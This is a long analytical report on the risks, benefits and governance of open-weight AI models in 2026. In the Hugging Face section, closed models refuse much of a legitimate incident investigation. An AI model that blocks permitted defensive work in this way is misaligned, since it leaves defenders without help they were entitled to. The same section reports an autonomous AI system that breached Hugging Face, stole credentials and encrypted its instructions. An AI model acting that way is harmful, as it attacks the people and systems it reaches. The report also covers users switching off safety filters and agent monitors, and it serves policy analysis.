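Comparing AI with the internet also measures the effect of AI in general rather than the effect of open weights. To isolate what a release adds, a trial would have to give one group an open model without refusals and another group a closed model with its safeguards on. If the second group did nearly as well, publishing the weights would add little risk, however dangerous AI in general had become. The same taxonomy notes that developers often keep details of their misuse tests secret. This keeps useful information from attackers, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to verify the results or compare them across companies.

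For 2026 models, the trial gives reason to doubt confident claims that AI can already turn novices into weapon-makers, but it does little to justify releasing a new model without testing it.

### When every release is only slightly worse

The OpenAI researchers who tested gpt-oss worried that a series of small steps could take open models past a danger level that no single release would cross. Suppose ten developers release models in turn and each adds 5% (an invented figure) to the risk that existed just before. Each can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but the increases compound to 63% of the original risk (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). A regulator that allowed any release adding less than 10% would have approved all ten.

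Developers do judge a new model's risk by comparing it with existing open models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the model's risk in offensive hacking as "Limited", on the grounds that its ability is "consistent with comparable open-weight models" and would not shift the balance between attack and defence. Its developer puts Beam ahead of every Western open model but behind the leading open models at hacking.

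This reasoning is sound on whether Beam gives hackers anything new, because they can already download a better model. If every developer released only models weaker than the strongest open one, the risk from the strongest open model would not rise. It rises gradually when developers count slightly better models as "comparable", or when the leading open developer compares its model with closed ones instead. Moonshot compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed models, and under its rule every advance by a closed developer raises the limit for open models.

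Defenders of marginal risk can fairly reply that if the tenth developer in the example held its model back, total risk would still be 55% above where it began, and the world would lose any good the model might have done. It would be absurd to blame that developer for the whole 63% increase. But this reply covers only one developer's share. Somebody also has to decide how much total risk is acceptable, and that question remains even if all ten developers accurately calculate that their own models add 5%.

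If developers measured each release against a fixed date as well as against the latest rival, the total increase would at least be visible. In the example, the tenth developer would report an increase of 5% over the latest rival and 63% since the fixed date. The developer can use the first figure to judge its own contribution, and a government could learn from the second that its defences are out of date.

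Releases will not all add the same amount of risk. The early image models did most of their damage immediately, while a hacking model might add almost nothing until it can complete a whole attack. The total risk can also fall without anyone recalling a model, because an old hacking model is less useful to hackers once people have fixed the flaws it can find, though nothing comparable makes the old image models less harmful.

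### Use that nobody sees

Only the developers of closed models can see what people ask for, so known cases of misuse will tend to involve closed models whether or not most misuse does. Researchers learn about misuse of open models only when someone boasts on a forum, shares the output or gets caught. Casper and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to weigh harms against benefits or even to find the best place to intervene.

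The 2026 International AI Safety Report puts open models less than a year behind closed ones in ability, according to Michigan Public. It also says that once weights are public, legitimate uses can be hard to tell from malicious ones, because features that help medicine or research can also help people who mean harm. It recommends that developers assess a model's potential for harm before release. These judgements concern ability and oversight, and don't measure how much harm open weights add.

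Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. This is some evidence that the models available until then were safe, because people would notice an engineered epidemic or a long blackout. Their warning not to mistake it for evidence of safety is therefore slightly too strong, but the evidence is weak. If open models created a 5% chance of such a disaster each year, two years would still pass without one about 90% of the time. The lack of reports about ordinary fraud is even weaker evidence, because victims can't tell which model wrote the message.

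## What is gained by publishing the weights?

Researchers and people who must keep data on their own machines gain most clearly, because they need a copy of the model, not just access to a service. Open weights have also lowered some but not all prices. In computer security, an open model helped one company investigate a serious attack when closed models refused to, but the reasoning behind that success does not apply well to biology.

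### Research and outside checks

Anyone who studies a closed model sees only what its developer's system sends back. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) finds that this access is enough to show that something is possible, or to propose solutions that researchers can check themselves. It is not enough to study the mechanisms inside a model, because that requires reading the internal representations as the model runs.

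Even simple tests of behaviour are unreliable on a closed model, because the developer can change the model between experiments. On a test of recognising prime numbers, the results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. The two GPT-3.5 versions are no longer available, so nobody can repeat the test on them. Closed services also add hidden instructions and filters, so a researcher can't tell which part of the system produced an answer. Many withhold the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, which a hospital would want when testing a diagnostic model's confidence.

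A researcher with the weights can keep using the same version of a model, run it without the surrounding software, and read the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. Michaelov and colleagues add that explaining why a model behaves as it does may also require its training data or code, which most companies keep private.

Much of what the public knows about failed safeguards comes from research on models with open weights. Hossain and colleagues could attack 21 models in the same way because they had the weights of each. Users of closed models benefit too, since closed developers frequently adopt techniques first developed on open models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Outside testers also don't need the company's permission. CAISI could run GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and Tse and colleagues point out that testers with the weights can use the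 same tools as real attackers. If testers find a serious problem, though, they can only warn people about it.

### Data and control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people who run a model on their own devices don't have to send sensitive data to another company. A clinic could use such a model on patient records, or in a place without a reliable internet connection. The privacy benefit is lost if the clinic uses the model through a hosting company, because the records then go to that company.

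Few organisations can run a large model well. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) points out that doing so takes specialised chips, machine-learning staff and constant monitoring. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, adds that banks and hospitals often want a supplier they can hold legally liable, and downloaded weights don't come with one.

People with their own copy of a model can also keep using it after a supplier or a government withdraws it. Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users to comply with a June 2026 American export-control order on the two models, Gizmodo reported. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the restrictions, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

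### Prices

When a company publishes a model's weights, any hosting firm can offer the model, so competition pushes its price towards the cost of renting the chips. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many AI providers. Between May and September 2025, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open models $0.23. Taboga calls this a sixfold difference, but the averages differ by a factor of about eight. Open models reached about 90% of the closed models' performance, yet closed models processed about 80% of the tokens. The study estimated that shifting work to open models would be worth about $25 billion a year.

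That $25 billion is a possible gain, which customers would get only where the cheaper model did the job. Another study of OpenRouter, *State of AI* (2026), found that people tended to use closed models for high-value tasks and open ones for large volumes of lower-value work. Even big price differences did not fully shift demand. A model with 90% of a closed model's performance may fail on the tasks that matter most to a customer.

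Customers have since moved toward other models. Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2026 but only 23% in July. Some of the rest went to closed models from other companies, and OpenRouter's customers can switch more easily than most. The four companies' weekly volume on the site still grew nearly fortyfold between January 2025 and July 2026.

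An open model is not always the cheap option. Some models also use many more tokens than others to reach an answer, so the price per token can mislead. Taboga therefore compares what it cost to run one standard set of tests on each model in July 2026:

| Model | Weights | Cost of the full test set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $3,443 |
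| Kimi K3 | Open | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $640 |

Kimi K3 was 29% cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol but almost four times as expensive as Grok 4.5, a closed model that scored slightly lower. It was also the slowest of the six models.

### Neglected users and concentrated power

Large vendors have little commercial reason to serve speakers of small languages. Tse and colleagues argue that open weights make it easier for someone else to fine-tune a model for these speakers, or for a specialised profession. Many countries could not train a model of their own. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research showing that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those have AI chips. An organisation elsewhere can still download a small model and adapt it to run on ordinary servers.

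Researchers have measured little of this benefit. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effects of open-weight models. They cite the code-sharing site GitHub, which counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, about twice as many as in 2023, and reported a surge in contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. These figures show wide interest, but not how much of the growth came from open weights or whether the projects were useful.

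The claim that openness spreads power has mixed support. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) cites research in which closed models took 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. Taboga also looked at share prices around Kimi K3's release in July 2026. Shares in Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.ai, fell 35% and those in its Chinese rival MiniMax fell 17%, while Alphabet fell 6.5% and Microsoft 0.5%. Other news was moving markets that week, including renewed fighting between the United States and Iran, so the release did not necessarily cause the falls. But they fit Taboga's argument that a strong open model hurts small AI developers more than companies that also own data centres, popular products and customer relationships. A new model can break up control over models while the same few companies keep control of these other assets.

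### The letter and Anthropic's reply

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter defending open weights, came out on 24 July with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), and Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August. In a reply published by Anthropic on 27 July, Dario Amodei agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

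The two documents ask governments for different things:

| Subject | The letter | Amodei's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | No "premature restrictions" | No ban on open weights as a category |
| Safety testing | No mandatory tests proposed | Mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed |
| Computing power | More access for start-ups and researchers | No sales of powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and action against smuggling |
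| Distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) | Narrow rules against unlawful extraction | A crackdown on industrial-scale operations |
| Public investment | Shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods | No request |

Neither side wants a general ban, so they mainly disagree about when to act. The letter favours protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release. Waiting for evidence of harm is reasonable when a maker can recall its product, but anyone may have a copy of a published model by the time it has demonstrably hurt people.

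Amodei's position has a gap too, because he does not say what should happen to an open model that fails the tests. If nobody may publish such a model, mandatory testing could become a ban on the most capable open models. Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year and that Amodei's statement leaves readers to work out what follows. Amodei also says that testing would have to be global to be effective, which means persuading China to take part.

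Both sides have money at stake. Shepard (2026) points out that wider use of open models could increase demand for Nvidia's chips. On the day of the launch, Constantin (2026) observed in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that the leading sellers of closed models would gain most from a crackdown on open ones.

Gomes also argues that restrictions push people towards suppliers and tools that nobody supervises. His evidence is indirect. He cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of AI chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using banned public AI tools. These examples show that people get around rules on chips and on AI tools at work, but not how many would get around a rule on weights or how much harm they would do.

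### The argument that openness helps defence

According to the letter, attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. This argument justifies publishing weights only if attackers will get comparable tools anyway, defenders can put open models to use at least as fast as attackers can, and fixes spread faster than attacks. If any of these assumptions is wrong, a release could help attackers more than defenders.

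If a company publishes a model weaker than existing open ones, attackers already have comparable tools, but releasing the strongest open model so far gives them a more capable one.

### The Hugging Face breach

The best evidence that defenders can quickly make use of open models comes from an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a campaign run entirely by an autonomous AI system. The attacker planted a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the company's data-processing system to run code on one of its machines, then stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters of computers over a weekend.

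To work out what had happened, Hugging Face gave a log of more than 17,000 events to AI agents. It first tried leading closed models through their APIs. The analysis required submitting real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

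Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The agents reconstructed the timeline, identified which credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later account that open models deciphered most of the instructions the attacker had encrypted. The stolen credentials and attack data never left the company's systems.

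Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, concluded that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open models are the fastest way to supply them (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Hugging Face's own disclosure is more cautious. It says the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advises defenders to choose and check a capable model they can run themselves before an attack happens.

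The case is strong evidence that an open model can be useful in an emergency, but weaker evidence that only an open model would have worked. By April 2026, Anthropic had introduced a programme that loosens restrictions for verified security professionals. That month, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) described being blocked over a question about settings in a common programming tool. The programme now has a level called Defense Access, which covers incident response and the analysis of malicious software. It is not publicly known whether Hugging Face had applied. If it had already been approved, it might have been able to use the closed models, but it would still have had to send them the attack data.

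GLM-5.2's tendency to comply with requests also makes it useful to attackers, as CAISI's tests suggested. Hugging Face benefited because the model complied without verifying who was using it, which would also benefit a criminal.

We can learn less from the breach about whether attackers will get comparable tools anyway. Hugging Face did not know at first which model had attacked it. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the incident had arisen from its own model testing. The attackers were closed models, at least one unreleased, so keeping the weights private had not prevented an attack. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) points out that an American company's defence came from a Chinese open model. But no criminal had obtained OpenAI's models, so the case doesn't show that criminals would soon have had equally good tools.

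The Hugging Face incident is also a poor test of whether fixes spread faster than attacks. Hugging Face was able to repair its system, rebuild the affected machines and replace the stolen credentials quickly because it controlled all of them. A company that sells software has to wait for its customers to install a fix, and GLM 5.3 turned Firefox fixes into working attacks during such a delay. The argument for openness is therefore strongest for an online service with its own security staff and weakest for a small organisation that updates its computers twice a year.

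### Biology

Amodei argues that biology may favour attackers much more strongly. He worries that a capable enough model could help someone use widely available materials to turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while building defences would take years. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to accelerate Covid-19 vaccines. A model might help design a vaccine faster, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions of people.

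Biological defenders also have less need for the weights to be open. Vaccine developers and public health laboratories are mostly established institutions that a closed developer can identify, and they usually plan their work months ahead. Waiting a week for approval would harm them much less than being refused in the middle of an investigation harmed Hugging Face. Some would still be worse off without open weights, especially in countries that the developer does not serve.

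The argument that openness helps defence therefore fails in biology if models become able to give serious help with a weapon. Amodei offers no measurement showing that they have reached that point. He leaves the question to testing, which can measure how much a model helps an attacker but not how fast factories, hospitals and governments would respond.

Alexander is less worried about acting late. He argues that AI would make biological attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would probably come first and governments would react to it. He admits that this warning might never come, because such attacks are rare and AI is progressing fast. A ban after a small attack would also leave copies of already released models in use, and some of those models might by then be more capable than the one used in the attack.

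### How far the comparison with software goes

The letter opens with the history of open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. It suggests that AI safety, like software security, may depend on letting more people test and strengthen the systems that society relies on.

The benefits of public scrutiny in open-source software carry over in part to open-weight models. Qi and colleagues found weaknesses in TAR that its developers had missed, much as outside programmers find bugs in published code. But weaknesses in a model are harder to fix. Because people can read source code, a programmer who finds a bug can often identify the faulty line, change it and check that the rest of the program still works. When a tester finds that a model gives dangerous advice, there is no single line to correct, because the behaviour comes from billions of numbers acting together. The usual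 remedy is more training, which can also change other behaviour, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

Fixes are also harder to apply to open models than to ordinary software. Software users have to install updates too, but they can often replace just the faulty component. A company that has fine-tuned an open model would lose its changes if it swapped in the corrected weights, so it has to fine-tune the new version and test it again. Tse and colleagues warn that when many products are built on a few base models, one flaw can cause failures in all of them, while a fix helps only where downstream developers adopt it.

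People who run open-weight models also have less reason to want the fix. The owner of a web server installs a security update because it protects the server, whereas stronger refusals in a model mainly protect people other than the one running it.

Taboga adds that open weights come from very expensive training runs, not from a community of volunteers, and that companies publish them for strategic reasons. Outsiders can repair a copy and share it, but few could afford to train the next base model, so they depend on the company to include their repairs in it.

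## How does a large company's backing change the safety review?

A large company can pay for safety tests that few community projects could afford, but its backing does not guarantee that anyone runs them or that the testers can stop a release. No published study appears to have measured whether company-backed open models are safer than other open models. The evidence comes from individual cases and from what developers write about their own work.

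### Who can stop a release

A sponsor is a company that trains, funds or hosts an open model, or supplies computing power for it. When a company trains and publishes its own model, its executives can order more tests or cancel the release. With other kinds of backing, the sponsor provides the money but someone else makes those decisions.

| Form of backing | Example | Who can delay or stop a release |
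|---|---|---|
| A company publishes its own model | OpenAI and gpt-oss | The company's executives |
| A company gives money or computing power to a project it doesn't run | Stability AI and Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Whoever holds the weights and the right to publish them; the sponsor only if its agreement includes a veto |
| A neutral foundation runs a shared project | The Linux Foundation | The project's governing body, under the foundation's rules |
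| Companies form an alliance | The Open Secure AI Alliance | Each member, for its own models |
| A company owns the hosting platform | Nvidia and Hugging Face, if the purchase goes through | The developer; the platform can only refuse to host the file |

A company that lends its chips to a project has the most influence during training, because it can refuse to supply more computing power until the developers test the model. Once the developers have the finished weights, the company needs a contract to stop them from releasing the model, and must enforce it before the weights spread.

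A neutral foundation holds a project's name and assets so that no single company controls the project. This can protect the project from a sponsor's commercial pressure, but the foundation will review a model's safety only if the foundation's rules require it.

### How Stable Diffusion was made

Stable Diffusion is an image generator that runs on an ordinary home computer. It starts with random noise in a compressed form of an image and removes the noise step by step, guided by a written description, until a picture remains.

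Several organisations contributed to Stable Diffusion. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* says that Patrick Esser of Runway, a creative software company, and Robin Rombach of a machine-vision research group at LMU Munich led the work, building on their own earlier research. Stability AI's staff and two non-profit groups, EleutherAI and LAION, supported them. LAION had assembled the training data, a list of billions of links to images with their captions. Hugging Face hosted the weights.

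Stability AI took public responsibility for the first release of Stable Diffusion. In August 2022 the company released the model to just over a thousand researchers. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) pointed out that it lacked the filters that kept OpenAI's DALL-E 2 from depicting public figures or producing very toxic images. Stability AI released the model to the public later that month. Its *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes efforts to ensure "a safe and ethical release", which drew on results from beta tests and on help from Hugging Face's legal, ethics and technology teams. The licence permitted commercial use but prohibited a list of harmful uses.

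At this stage it was fairly clear who to ask about safety, because Stability AI had announced the model and described the precautions, which Hugging Face had helped with.

### The dispute over version 1.5

In October 2022 Runway published version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion on Hugging Face, and Stability AI asked the platform to take it down, calling it a leak of its intellectual property. A Hugging Face employee, julien-c, announced the request in a public thread titled *Legal issue(s)*. The employee marked the rights to the model as disputed, reserved the option of disabling the files, and asked both companies to explain themselves in public.

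Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, replied that there had been no breach. He described the model as a continuation of research by Esser and Rombach, and thanked Stability AI for its "compute donation", which implied that Stability AI had no claim on the result. Stability AI then withdrew its request, and Hugging Face closed the thread.

One user in the thread argued that Runway needed nobody's permission to release version 1.5, because it was an earlier version with more training, and the licence on earlier versions gave everyone an irrevocable right to distribute models derived from them. This reading of the licence is plausible, but the two companies might also have had a private agreement. Hugging Face said it did not know what they had agreed.

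The takedown request and Runway's reply were both about ownership, not safety. Some users believed that, after a complaint from Anna Eshoo, a member of the US Congress, Stability AI had been holding back version 1.5 to make explicit images harder to produce. If they were right, the company's safety review ended when Runway, a partner with a copy of the weights, decided to publish them.

Others replied that holding back version 1.5 would have achieved little, because version 1.4 was already public and people had quickly learned to switch off its filter. That is a good argument about version 1.5, but it also means that the most important decision was to release version 1.4 in August, which Stability AI had made itself.

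### Abuse images in the training data

In December 2023, Stanford researchers found that a major LAION dataset included hundreds of images of child sexual abuse. Developers had trained many popular open image generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, on this data. IEEE Spectrum reported that Runway created that version and Stability AI paid for the computing power used to produce the dataset and train the model.

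When IEEE Spectrum asked the companies about it, Runway did not respond. A Stability AI spokesperson said the company had not released or maintained version 1.5, and pointed to safeguards it had since added. Stability AI had not published the file, but two years earlier it had claimed the file as its property. The spokesperson did not address whether a company that pays for a dataset should make sure someone checks it before training starts.

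An image model can combine things it has learned separately, so one trained on adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children might produce abuse images without having seen any. IEEE Spectrum's explanation that models can create these images because they have seen examples is therefore probably too simple, though the real images may have contributed. Offenders can also fine-tune a model on their own material. Dataset builders should remove abuse images in any case, because every copy harms the children in them, but removing them would not alone have made Stable Diffusion safe.

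LAION took the dataset offline and published a cleaned version in August 2024. The cleaned version can help people who train new models but doesn't change existing models. The same month, Runway's copy of version 1.5 disappeared from Hugging Face, nearly two years after its release. People who had already downloaded the model kept their copies, and users unconnected to Runway uploaded it to Hugging Face again.

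Each organisation could therefore describe its part as limited. LAION had collected links, the Munich group had done research, Stability AI had paid for computing, Runway had uploaded a file and Hugging Face had stored it. Any of the first four could have insisted on a review of the training data before the release, but none of them could undo the release afterwards.

### BLOOM's public governance

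BLOOM, a language model released in July 2022, had a different kind of backing. More than a thousand researchers built it through BigScience, a project coordinated by Hugging Face, and trained it on a French public supercomputer. Working groups debated the data, ethics and licence during development. The project published a charter of shared values. It also wrote a licence that prohibited specific uses and required anyone who shared a modified copy to pass on the restrictions.

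Stable Diffusion's licence had similar restrictions, so licensing does not explain why the two projects turned out so differently. A more important difference is that BigScience's members had agreed on how to make decisions before they had a model to publish. No sponsor later claimed that a partner had leaked the weights.

The comparison is weaker evidence that public governance prevents harm. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters, far too many to run on a home computer, and offenders had much less use for a text model of its quality than for an image generator. BigScience's discussions also dealt mostly with data rights, languages and acceptable uses, not with how a skilled attacker could modify the model.

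Few projects could copy the arrangement today. BigScience depended on a government giving researchers a large amount of computing time, and training a leading model now takes far more. Most groups that want to build a strong open model need a company's chips and have to negotiate with the company over who decides on the release.

### What developers report

Casper and colleagues surveyed what developers of popular open models had written about safeguards. They selected the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face, as of 15 October 2025, among those that had released a foundation model that year. They read the technical report or model card for each organisation's most downloaded model and recorded how much it said about five kinds of safeguard.

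Six of the ten documents mentioned choosing or filtering training data for safety, though mostly in a paragraph or less:

| Space given to safety-related data curation | Developers |
|---|---|
| A dedicated section | IBM |
| A paragraph | Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI |
| One to three sentences | Alibaba, Google |
| No mention | DeepSeek, LG, Z.ai, and GSAI-ML, a university group |

Some of the paragraphs described safety training after pretraining but not filtering of the pretraining data. Only OpenAI reported testing a tampered model. No developer mentioned training a model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages or making copies traceable. Casper and colleagues also checked six image and video generators, most of which are known to have been used for deepfakes, and found that only two of the developers mentioned removing unsafe training data. The documents for the first Stable Diffusion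 models were among those that covered none of the five safeguards.

The researchers stress that developers may have used safeguards their documents do not mention. They also did not assess whether the reported measures worked. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia had published separate safety filters, which the survey left out because users can disable them.

All six developers that mentioned data curation are large technology companies. This fits the idea that corporate backing leads to more safety work, but there are other explanations. Large companies tend to publish longer, more polished reports. They also build more capable models, which need more testing whoever makes them. LG, also a very large company, mentioned none of the five safeguards in its report.

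Researchers would have to compare equally capable models with and without corporate backing, and find out what testers did, to isolate the effect of a sponsor. Such pairs are rare because hardly anyone can afford to train a strong model without help from a company or a government. The survey does show that wealthy developers don't always publish tampering tests. The review by Paskov and colleagues of models released up to April 2026 suggests that this had not changed much.

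Community groups can also do safety research that companies have not published, as EleutherAI and its partners did in *Deep Ignorance*. But those experiments used small models, and a larger test would have needed more money.

### What a sponsor can add

OpenAI's attack on its own gpt-oss before release is the best argument for corporate backing. The attack required training systems and biology data that an outside group would have struggled to obtain.

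Sponsors can also build safety tools and give them away. Nvidia publishes Garak, a program that checks a model for data leaks and for prompts that get around its safeguards. In September 2026 it announced a set of controls for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. One of them, OpenShell, limits what an agent can reach on a computer and works with both open and closed models. Another, Sentry, monitors the agent from a separate chip. Nvidia says Sentry can stop an agent within milliseconds if it steps outside its limits.

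These controls could prevent accidents, because an agent cannot easily tamper with a monitor on a different chip. But an owner can leave them out, as with a published filter. They also help Nvidia's business. IT-Online's *Tech giants raise the AI safety bar* (2026) reports that Sentry runs on Nvidia's BlueField-4 processors and that OpenShell barely slows work down on its Vera chips, although outsiders can adapt OpenShell for Arm and Intel processors.

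A large sponsor also has a reputation to protect, which gives it a reason to test carefully. This safeguard is stronger when the sponsor's name is on the release. Otherwise, the sponsor can protect its reputation just as well by distancing itself from the model, as Stability AI did when reporters asked about Stable Diffusion 1.5. OpenAI would find this harder with gpt-oss, because it trained, named and published the model.

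### What pulls the other way

Companies that sell chips and cloud services earn more when people run more models, whoever made them. Nvidia has a particular reason to want good open models. Jolyen points out in *Jensen Huang’s Resignation Raises Questions Over Nvidia’s Open AI Strategy* that Google and OpenAI are developing their own processors, and that businesses or governments that run open models on their own machines are alternative customers for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has also invested in companies that develop models, including Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, and agreed to pay $6 billion to license technology from the coding start-up Poolside.

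A sponsor can want safe models and still have too little reason to pay for testing, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose another month of tests would cost $5 million and delay $20 million in sales, but would prevent an expected $100 million in harm to the public (the figures are invented). If the sponsor expects a bad release to cost it $10 million in lost trust, it saves money by skipping the tests, even though society would be much better off with them.

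Sharing a project makes this worse. If four organisations split the blame equally, each expects to lose only $2.5 million, so none would pay even the $5 million for the tests on its own. They could agree to split the cost, but someone has to propose that before the release, and each can hope that another will pay. Casper and colleagues likewise think private companies have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for open models. They add that some major developers hinder outsiders' good-faith safety tests with legal terms or technical obstacles.

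Competition also shortens safety reviews. Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 compete with the leading American ones at much lower cost, and according to Fortune (2026) this has fed concerns in Washington about falling behind. The European bank Revolut reported that its coding costs fell by 90% after it moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models. A sponsor that delays its model for another round of tests can lose such customers to a developer that releases sooner.

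People in the industry disagree about who should do the checking. In Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, Mazin Gilbert, who directs the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, puts the responsibility on the business that deploys a system. He says it must invest in security and see that someone fixes the vulnerabilities. That is reasonable for flaws in the business's own product, but the business can't inspect training data that the developer keeps private or control strangers who download the same model. Only the developer, or a sponsor with a veto, can deal with those problems before release.

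### The Open Secure AI Alliance

On 27 July 2026, three days after the open letter in defence of open weights, Nvidia and other companies launched the Open Secure AI Alliance. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists Microsoft, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face and EleutherAI among the founding partners. Within about a week the alliance had more than 120 members. But Google and OpenAI did not join, even though they had backed the letter, and Anthropic neither backed the letter nor joined the alliance, as Shivam noted. In October Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported that Meta was not a member either. The alliance lacks Google, OpenAI and Meta, three of the largest American publishers of open weights.

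Members develop and share security tools. Some protect the person running a model. For example, Hugging Face's Safetensors is a file format for weights that prevents a downloaded file from running hidden code when opened. Others help developers find weaknesses. Microsoft has published a program that automates attacks on a model, and another that turns a past incident into a test that developers can repeat whenever their software changes. Mistral contributed the weights of Shieldstral, a filter that looks for unsafe text and images.

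These tools will help companies that already want to be careful, but they do little against deliberate misuse.

The alliance also has announced no power over its members' releases. Neither its launch announcement nor its August proposals set out tests a model must pass or name anyone who could delay a release. At the launch, Nvidia said that SpaceXAI planned to publish the weights of its Grok models. SpaceXAI will decide on its own when to do that and how much to test them first.

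The August proposals could still help everyone learn more about accidents. Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes a group whose members would confidentially report incidents and near misses involving AI agents. The group would inform those affected, look for controls that keep failing and publish advice based on the evidence. Confidentiality should encourage companies to report embarrassing failures, though it would also make the conclusions harder for outsiders to check. The group will learn little from these reports about criminals who run open models on their own hardware, because those criminals will not submit any.

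On 14 September the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that the alliance had joined it, which gives Nvidia's competitors some protection against Nvidia running the group for its own benefit. The foundation now vets organisations that want to join, but not their models. Hundreds are waiting, according to Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy. The foundation is more neutral between companies than it is on policy towards open models. On the day of the launch it published *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), a title that favours openness.

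Weatherford was frank about the political purpose, telling a conference in Prague that the White House and legislators were discussing new laws on open and closed models and that Nvidia wanted to "get ahead of the conversation". The launch announcement calls for policymakers to treat open models as defensive assets and avoid blanket restrictions. Weatherford also conceded that market pressures would lead some members to ask whether sharing was best for their company. The lobbying motive doesn't make the tools any worse, but membership isn't evidence that a company has tested its own models well.

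### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, about 86 times the platform's annualised revenue of $150 million, according to The Next Web (2026). Nvidia presumably values the platform for much more than its current income. More than 18 million people use Hugging Face to share over 3 million models. Nvidia is already the largest contributor, with more than 500 models.

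Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised in his announcement that the platform would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's chips. He also said Nvidia could help with safety and model evaluation.

Extra money could make a difference there. Casper and colleagues report that platforms like Hugging Face struggle to find and remove models that break their rules, partly because there are so many. If a basic test of a modified model cost $50 (an assumed figure), testing 3 million models would cost $150 million, as much as Hugging Face's annual revenue. Most of those models probably don't need the test, and the platform could begin with the most popular ones. Nvidia could easily pay for that, but its announcement doesn't include a budget, tests or a deadline.

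The purchase would also create a conflict of interest. Hugging Face decides which models to remove, and in the Stable Diffusion dispute it reserved the option of disabling Runway's files. If Nvidia owned it, Hugging Face would make these decisions about its parent company's models and those of competitors. It might be lenient with a popular but risky model that leads people to buy chips, or stricter with a rival's model. Neither has happened, and Nvidia would risk driving developers to other sites if it did either openly.

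Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) raises the question of whether Nvidia will steer developers towards its products. The company could keep every promise about openness and still make its own models and chips the easiest choice in less noticeable ways, such as through search rankings or default settings. Hugging Face could also use these methods to improve safety, for instance by ranking well-tested models higher.

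The US Department of Justice has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia gain control of a basic distribution point for AI, and how Nvidia might use the platform to harm rivals, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. These questions about competition could lead to conditions that keep the platform open to Nvidia's rivals, but they do not cover how carefully Hugging Face checks the models it hosts.

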